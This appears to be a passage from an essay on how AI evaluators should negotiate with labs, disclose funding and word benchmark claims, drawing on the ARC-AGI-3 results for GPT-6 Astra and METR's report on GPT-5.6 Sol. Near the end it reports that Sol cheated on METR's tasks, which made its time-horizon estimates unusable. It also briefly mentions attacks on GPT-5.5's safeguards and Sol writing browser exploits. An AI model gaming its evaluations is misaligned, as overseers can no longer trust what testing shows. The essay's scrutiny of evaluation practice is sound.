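Evaluators also need rules for their own staff. METR tells employees to base comments about labs only on public information. Employees may say that one lab's model did better than another's on a particular kind of task, but outside official statements they should avoid sweeping claims, such as that no lab is close to having some ability. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, was speaking officially when he called Astra "the best model we've ever tested", but a similar rule would have prompted him to name the test, and perhaps to add that ARC Prize had published no verified score for Fable 5.

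### What medical researchers agree with sponsors

Medical researchers have standard answers to many of these questions. Good Publication Practice, a voluntary guideline last updated in 2022, covers company-sponsored research. It advises companies and authors to agree on their roles in writing before starting work on a publication. Authors should have access to the data, and the publication should disclose the company's funding and involvement.

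The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has a standard disclosure form on which authors list all support for the work since they began planning it, and other relevant financial ties from the past three years. They also list any equipment, materials, gifts and services they received. AI evaluators could use the form almost unchanged, and free computing credits would clearly belong on it. If ARC Prize had filled one in for Astra, readers would know who paid for the runs.

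The editors also advise authors to avoid contracts that let a sponsor interfere with their analysis or their freedom to publish. OpenAI's right of approval over METR's reports would not meet that standard. Trial contracts do commonly give the sponsor a month or two to read a manuscript, and extra time to file a patent if needed, before the researchers can publish. An AI lab could have the same limited right on a shorter schedule, perhaps two working days to identify confidential material before the evaluator can publish.

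But these rules mainly cover journal articles and conference presentations. They did not stop AstraZeneca from announcing an old figure in a press release, and an AI launch page is much more like a press release than a journal article.

### Which laws apply

American advertising rules probably cover some evaluators' quotations. The Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides explain how the agency applies the general ban on deceptive advertising. An advertisement must clearly disclose any connection between the endorser and the seller that could affect how much people trust the endorsement and that the audience wouldn't expect. Someone presented as an expert must have used that expertise to examine the product. A company may not distort an endorser's opinion by taking the endorsement out of context.

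Kamradt's quotation on the Astra page looks like an endorsement, since OpenAI used it to promote a product on sale. A hidden connection would be hard to show, because readers probably expect a lab to provide access for testing and there is no public evidence of an OpenAI donation. The failure to mention the harness is a better basis for a complaint, but ARC Prize left it out of its own summary too, so OpenAI could reasonably answer that it hadn't distorted anything.

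Epoch's case is worse. Its associate director publicly praised o3's FrontierMath score without having checked it, after OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch disclosed the funding in a line in the fifth version of a paper, which is not a clear disclosure by the Guides' standard. However, o3 wasn't yet on sale, so it is uncertain whether the praise counted as advertising. The commission also has little power over genuine nonprofits, so any case would probably be against the lab. The Guides give an evaluator a good argument in negotiations, but no quick way to get a page corrected.

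Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a frontier model, including the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

SB 53 doesn't cover a puzzle score or a gold medal, but METR's findings on automated AI research and the UK institute's attacks on GPT-5.5's safeguards are much closer to its subject. When a developer describes outsiders' involvement, it should include details like OpenAI's admission that the institute couldn't verify the final safeguards. But the law gives evaluators no right to see or correct what a lab writes about them.

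Securities law matters more now that Anthropic is a listed company, as Google's parent company has long been. The Associated Press reported Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026. Regulation FD, an American rule, generally requires listed companies that give important unpublished information to investors or market professionals to give it to the public too. The rule does not normally cover disclosures to journalists, or to people who have agreed to keep the information confidential, so embargoed briefings and pre-release testing can continue.

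Insider trading law is a bigger risk for the evaluator. An employee who knows that an unreleased model has failed a safety test and that the lab may delay its release could have information that would move the share price. Trading on it or passing it to a friend who trades could be illegal. METR already warns staff against betting on public prediction markets about subjects where they may have inside knowledge. Evaluators that test listed companies' models should have an equally explicit rule about trading shares.

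### Terms to put in the contract

An evaluator may not be able to get every term it wants, especially if it needs early access more than the lab needs the evaluation. It has most leverage over its own quotation, which it can refuse to supply. It can also wait and test the released model, for which OpenAI's confidentiality terms are looser. These six terms would have prevented or reduced problems in the earlier cases:

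1. The evaluator approves every quotation in its final context, including the heading above it, the scores beside it and any translation. OpenAI's page quoted Kamradt on "human parity" without the harness, and the Japanese version made ARC Prize's judgment look like OpenAI's own.
2. The lab shows the evaluator the final page, with its tables and footnotes, and not only an early draft. OpenAI's embargoed draft gave Astra's score as 98.6%, while the published page had 99.9% from a different run.
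3. The evaluator may publish its full results at the same time as the lab. Some reporters led with Astra's 62.7% or gave both scores on launch day because ARC Prize had already posted them.
4. The evaluator may publicly correct any false or selective use of its name or results without the lab's approval. AstraZeneca's monitoring board had no such right and depended on NIAID to make its objection public.
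5. The lab keeps a dated public log of every figure it changes after publication, with the reason. OpenAI kept no such log on the Astra page, so a Fortune reporter had to compare archived copies.
6. The evaluator may disclose who paid, what data the lab could see and what the lab could block. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that the company was involved in FrontierMath at all.

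## How to word the claim

Even with a contractual right to check its quotation, an evaluator has to write a sentence that stays accurate when someone copies it without the surrounding page. ARC Prize came close in December 2024, when it opened its written report on o3 with a sentence that included the 75.7% score, the test set, the $10,000 limit, and the fact that OpenAI had trained the model on the public puzzles. The only weak word was "breakthrough", directly before the number. Greg Kamradt's sentence about GPT-6 Astra, nearly two years later, was less informative. He left out the harness, and few readers of OpenAI's page could have known what "our" baseline was.

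### Version, condition and measure

A claim should name the version tested. "o3" referred to different models in December 2024 and April 2025. "Astra" is now ambiguous too, because OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Faisal reports at 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Where an unreleased version's name may be confidential or a general audience wouldn't recognise it, the claim can use a description such as "a pre-release version of o3". That wording would have prepared readers for the weaker model that customers got. Scores quoted from a lab's page also need a date, since Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI was still changing figures for Astra after publishing them.

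The test condition belongs in the same sentence as the number. ARC Prize did this for one of the two claims in its launch-day post on X, which Marcus (2026) reproduces in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. It gave the scores as 63% and "99% via a new provider adapter harness". On the next line it wrote that Astra "surpasses human performance on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels", without naming the harness or the measure. The 96% is the share of levels on which Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline, but a reader could easily think it was the share that Astra solved and people didn't.

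A benchmark score depends partly on "a bundle of less visible choices" about settings and prompts, as OpenAI argued in July. One sentence can't list every condition, so the evaluator can include whichever one changes the score most and put the rest in a table. Changing the harness changed Astra's score by between 36 and 80 points. Changing the reasoning effort changed it by only 3 points with the Provider Adapter, but by 45 with the Standard harness. So "99.9% with OpenAI's memory features" is enough for the higher score, but the lower one should also include the reasoning effort, as in "62.7% at maximum effort with the Standard harness".

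The verb before the number matters as well. Astra *scored* 62.7%, but it would be wrong to write that it *solved* 62.7% of the games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives the rule for a completed level, apart from a cap on very efficient play:

level score = (human baseline actions / model's actions)²

A model that finishes every level but needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. Astra's 62.7% could mean that it finished every level using about 26% more actions than the baseline, or that it played efficiently but left some levels unfinished.

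### Comparing like with like

OpenAI compared Astra's 99.9% with an older model's score from a different harness. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* set the 99.9% beside "an average human tester's 48%", but the 48% is OpenAI's estimate for the public games, and Astra's score comes from the semi-private ones. Nobody can correct for the difference, because ARC Prize described the private games as significantly more difficult in the benchmark paper but describes the public ones as harder in its testing policy.

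ARC Prize worded its claim better for a third setup, PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run its own code. It warned that the results were for the model and its tools together, and that its human testers had no such tools.

On launch day, an evaluator may not have a comparable score for the older model, and a score without a comparison means little to most readers. The evaluator can still publish a score that isn't directly comparable if it states the difference, as in "GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, with a different harness."

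### Who did what

Readers also need to know what the evaluator did to be able to vouch for the number. These verbs run from strongest to weakest:

| Verb | What the evaluator must have done | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reproduced | Run the lab's test again on the same version, under the same conditions, and got a result that agrees | None of the AI launches described above clearly qualifies |
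| Ran | Carried out the test and kept the records | ARC Prize on GPT-6 Astra |
| Verified | Checked a particular result against the answers or records behind it | The olympiad's coordinators on Google's proofs |
| Reviewed | Read the lab's evidence and judged whether it supports the conclusion | METR on Anthropic's risk report |
| Was shown | Seen the result, or a summary of it | Epoch AI on o3's 25.2% |

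"Reproduced" comes first because it requires everything "ran" requires, plus agreement with someone else's result. Epoch AI's later test of o3 was neither a reproduction nor a failed reproduction, because both the model and the problems had changed.

"Verified" is the most problematic word. ARC Prize uses it only for scores from its hidden tasks that went through its official process. For Astra, this meant that ARC Prize ran the test itself, but a general reader may think it only checked OpenAI's figures. "ARC Prize ran the test" is clearer and makes a stronger claim. Evaluators also need to state exactly what they verified. The olympiad's coordinators, for example, verified five proofs but couldn't verify how a model had produced them.

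The ranking is imperfect because reviewers who spend several weeks with a lab's records may understand a result better than a tester who had the model for three days. An evaluator can address this by stating how long it worked or what access it had, as in "We reviewed OpenAI's records for three weeks." It should avoid using "evaluated", "assessed" or "validated" on their own, since each could mean anything in the table. If it has only seen a score, it can write, "OpenAI showed us this score. We have not checked it."

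### What the evaluator didn't test, and what it thinks

In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that its testing "focused on measuring model capabilities rather than alignment". This statement is useful because many readers would expect a safety organisation to have tested both. ARC Prize also said in 2024 that it hadn't tested a version of o3 that wasn't trained on the practice puzzles.

An evaluator should name the untested thing that readers are most likely to assume it tested, because a long list would hide the one that matters. For METR, that is often whether the model is safe to release. For Astra, it was whether the model could do the same outside small puzzle games. ARC Prize covered this near the end of its post but not in the quotation it gave OpenAI.

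Evaluators should put inferences in a separate sentence from the measurement. When ARC Prize wrote of a "breakthrough 75.7%", anyone who quoted the phrase repeated the opinion along with the score. InterMune did something much worse when it announced data "demonstrating" a survival benefit that the trial hadn't demonstrated.

An evaluator should interpret its results as well as report them. It usually understands its test better than anyone else, and if it doesn't interpret the result, the lab will. It can state the result first and then give its interpretation in a new sentence that begins with "We think". Each sentence will then still be accurate if a newspaper prints it without the other.

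### Five words to handle carefully

"Human parity" has no clear meaning unless the evaluator says which humans set the baseline. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed its baseline for each level from the second-best player to the median player among those who completed it. This and another scoring change raised scores by only about half a point, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, but a claim to match "the human baseline" now referred to different people.

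The accurate phrase is "the median person who completed the level," not ARC Prize's "the median tested human," because the baseline leaves out the many testers who didn't complete the level. In ARC Prize's table for the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts (42%), so on the last level of many games the typical tester has no action count to beat.

ARC Prize had also defined success in advance. It wrote in its paper that beating ARC-AGI-3 meant matching human efficiency on average across the private games, and that its official leaderboard would use no special harness. Astra came within a tenth of a point of a perfect score, but only under a condition that ARC Prize added later. An evaluator that sets a threshold in advance should announce success only under the original conditions, or disclose that the conditions changed.

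**"Saturated"** should mean that a benchmark no longer separates strong models. On its launch page, OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates" three benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4. But in OpenAI's own table, five models score from 73.2% to 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, so that benchmark still separates them. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is a better example of saturation because six models score between 92.6% and 96.0%. OpenAI could have written that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a hacking test, and nearly perfect scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3, the latter with OpenAI's memory features.

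**"Breakthrough"** is a judgment about importance that usually takes time to make. An evaluator can give the old and new scores instead. "About 50% for o1 Pro and 76% for o3" would have let readers judge the size of the jump themselves.

**"Independent"** can refer to an evaluator's funding, its methods or its right to publish. METR called its work on Sol "an independent external evaluation" directly below a note that OpenAI had to approve the post. The word was defensible because METR took no fee and chose its own tests, but many readers would think it also meant METR could publish without approval. The wording "METR chose the tests, and OpenAI had to approve this report" is longer but much harder to misread.

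**"First"** is a claim about all earlier work, including work the evaluator has never seen. It is safe when the evaluator controls everything being compared. ARC Prize can call ARC-AGI-3 the "first formal measure of learning efficiency in the ARC-AGI series" because it made the series. Calling Astra the first AI system to get close to 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 games would have been risky, since Zeng and colleagues had reported about 99% on the public games in July. "The first model to pass 90% in our tests" would avoid the problem if the evaluator's records support it.

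### How precise is 75.7%?

ARC Prize tested o3 on 100 semi-private puzzles. The usual formula for the standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is

√(0.757 × 0.243 / 100) ≈ 0.043

or about 4.3 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 8.4 points either way, so the 95% range runs from roughly 67% to 84%. To narrow that to two points either way, ARC Prize would have needed nearly 1,800 puzzles.

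The calculation treats the 100 puzzles as a random sample from a much larger supply of similar ones. It also assumes that success on one puzzle doesn't affect the chance of success on another, and that each puzzle is scored as either right or wrong (a binomial model). The last assumption can't be exactly true, because 75.7 isn't a whole number of puzzles. ARC Prize presumably gave partial credit for some, in which case the formula slightly overstates the uncertainty.

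A different problem is that small samples make the range too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated many tests of different sizes and found that with 100 questions, the usual 95% range contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which corrects for small samples, or a Bayesian one. For o3, the Wilson interval is about 66% to 83%. The correction is small here but matters much more for scores near the top of the scale. For a perfect score such as GPT-6.2 Astra's, the usual formula gives zero uncertainty. If each of the 55 semi-private games counted as passed or failed, the Wilson interval would still go down to about 93%.

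The levels of one ARC-AGI-3 game share rules, so a model that works out the rules early has a better chance on all of them. Solving 96% of levels, as Astra did, is therefore weaker evidence than solving 96% of unrelated puzzles would be.

o3's larger run scored 87.5%, with a Wilson interval of about 80% to 93%, which includes the 85% that Kamradt called the human threshold. ARC Prize could accurately say that o3 scored above 85% on these puzzles, but not that it would probably do so on a new set.

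None of these ranges accounts for the choice of harness, differences between versions of o3 or the effect of training on similar puzzles. ARC Prize now believes such training has affected newer models' scores on its first two benchmarks. It found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's number code for colors in its reasoning, although the prompt contained neither the code nor the benchmark's name. This doesn't show how much practice helped o3 in 2024, but if practice raises a score by ten points, the interval moves up too and looks just as precise.

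A careful sentence about the smaller run could read: "A pre-release version of o3 scored 76% on 100 hidden puzzles, give or take eight points, after being trained on public puzzles of the same kind."

### "Human parity" in three lengths

In the quotation on OpenAI's page, Kamradt wrote that Astra "surpassed our human action-efficiency baseline on 96% of levels", and then that it was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". A spoken version could be:

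> In ARC Prize's tests, GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's memory software usually needed fewer moves than a typical person who solved the same puzzle.

"GPT-6 Astra" replaces "Astra" because there is now a GPT-6.2 Astra. "ARC Prize's" replaces "our" because, in the Japanese version of the page, OpenAI presented ARC Prize's baseline as its own. The memory software is mentioned before the result so that nobody can remove it by cutting the sentence short. "Usually" stands for 96% because the figure is hard to take in by ear. "A typical person who solved the same puzzle" explains the baseline and excludes people who gave up. "Moves" is plainer than "action efficiency".

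The wording no longer includes "human parity" because the phrase was too easy to repeat without its limit. Kamradt had limited it to "the benchmark", but The Next Web later described Astra as a system that "reaches human parity on novel problem-solving".

A pull quote has room for both scores:

> In ARC Prize's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games under standard conditions and 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features. A score of 100% means playing about as efficiently as the people who finished each level. ARC Prize is not claiming that the model is AGI.

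The claim includes both scores in one sentence because OpenAI had reason to quote only the higher one. It omits the 96% because that figure came from a different run, which scored 98.6%. It includes "about" because a model can play some levels slightly less efficiently than the baseline and still score 100% by earning extra credit on others. It includes the denial of AGI because OpenAI launched the model with an AGI slogan.

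This version also drops "the best model we've ever tested", since ARC Prize had no verified ARC-AGI-3 score for Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest competitors. Kamradt's "meaningful step change" moves to the written summary, where ARC Prize can label it as an opinion:

> ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 at each of six reasoning settings with each of two harnesses. Its best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's reasoning. In the adapter run at maximum effort, on 96% of levels it used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. We ran each combination of setting and harness only once, and we did not test the model on work outside these games. We think the result is a large advance in learning unfamiliar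 games, but we are not claiming that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

The summary adds the number of runs, because a single run can't show how much the score would vary. It also explains each harness at first mention. ARC Prize would need to specify whether the 96% covers only the semi-private games and whether customers got exactly the version it tested, because its post on Astra leaves both unclear.

OpenAI might have refused to print even the pull quote, which is less exciting than the original. Kamradt could then have offered the spoken line, or declined to be quoted and relied on ARC Prize's own post.

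### When no single number is sound

With Astra, ARC Prize had two usable scores that answered different questions, so it was right to print both. METR was in a harder position with GPT-5.6 Sol, because its three estimates of the time horizon depended on how it treated cheating and it trusted none of them. The opening sentence should then be about the failure to measure:

> We could not reliably estimate how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete. Our estimates ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on whether we counted the model's cheating as failure or success.

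Both ends of the range appear in the same sentence as the reason they differ, so a reporter who copies either number will probably copy the reason too. An average of the estimates would be worse than any of them, because it wouldn't correspond to any consistent way of treating the cheating.

An evaluator should also say when missing answers prevent it from giving a score. For the released o3 at its high setting, ARC Prize could have written, "We have no score for this setting because the model returned only 37 of 100 answers." Depending on the other 63, the score could have been from about 30% to 93%.

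### Disclosure in one or two sentences

Readers need to know who paid, what each side could see and what the lab could block. For Lark 2, the imaginary bookkeeping model, an evaluator could write:

> The maker of Lark 2 gave us free access and $40,000 in computing credit but no fee. It saw our draft two days before publication and could remove trade secrets, but not change our conclusions.

METR's version for Sol would have to include a less comfortable fact:

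> OpenAI gave us free access, paid us no fee, and had the legal right to block conclusions based on its confidential information. We changed none of our conclusions after its review.

The legal right comes before the reassurance because it applies whatever OpenAI chose to do this time.

In December 2024, Epoch AI needed to disclose who ran the test as well as who funded the problems. Once OpenAI allowed it to discuss the arrangement publicly, Epoch could have posted: "OpenAI paid us to create these problems and has access to most of them. It ran this test itself, and we have not checked the score."

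A speaker with time for only one fact should give the one that would most change how much a listener trusts the score. Here that fact is the access, which the shorter "We received support from OpenAI" leaves out.

### Do careful claims get ignored?

A qualified claim can still get attention, though an evaluator might worry that reporters will skip it and use the lab's bolder one. The medical experiments found no clear loss of coverage from more careful press releases, although they couldn't rule out a small one. On the first day of the Astra launch, Buntz put both results in a headline, 62.7% first and then "near-perfect with custom adapter". ARC Prize's post on X also gave both scores, and it had 293,000 views when Marcus's newsletter captured it. Neither example shows how much attention a bolder claim would have received.

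The objection is stronger against vague hedges. "Benchmarks have limitations" would be true whatever Astra had scored, so it gives a reporter nothing to use. "With OpenAI's memory features" makes the claim more specific, and it gave some reporters a better story than the score alone. An evaluator can cut or move to the methods page any caveat that applies equally to every test it has run.

### Understatement is also an error

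Too much caution can hide real progress. In the spring of 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which still looked poor. But with the memory settings OpenAI uses in its own products, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, where OpenAI put the average human tester at 48%. Both figures come from OpenAI, which has an interest in the result. If they are roughly right, people who relied on the 7.8% thought AI was nowhere near human performance when Sol could already score about four-fifths as high as the average tester.

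ARC Prize's original comparison also made AI look further behind than it was. Its paper contrasted humans, who "can solve 100% of the environments", with AI systems that scored below 1%. A headline in The Decoder drew much the same contrast with untrained humans. But the 100% means that at least two people, usually out of about ten, finished each game, while the AI figure is an efficiency score. The average person's efficiency score was about 48%, so the gap in March was still very large, but about half the size the comparison suggested.

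Corrections can also overstate their case. Astra's score came from a better model as well as a better harness, yet TNW headlined its follow-up "OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model". The harness made a large difference, but Sol scored only 38.3% with similar features, although that was on the public games.

Understating a dangerous capability can do more harm than overstating it. On a set of recent browser vulnerabilities, Sol produced working attacks 5.5% of the time in a test limited to 300 turns, and 11.5% of the time when it hit fewer limits. The set contains only 20 vulnerabilities, so chance may explain some of the difference. Still, anyone planning defenses around the lower figure could have underestimated the threat by about half.

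An evaluator should avoid saying that a model "cannot" do something unless it has tried hard to get the model to succeed. It is safer to say that the model "did not" do it under the conditions tested. In July, ARC Prize could have written: "GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with our minimal harness. We have not tested it with the memory features that customers get, and it may do much better with them." For a test of hacking or weapons skills, the evaluator should lead with the highest result it trusts, name the setup that produced it, and add "at least" if scores were still rising when the test ended.
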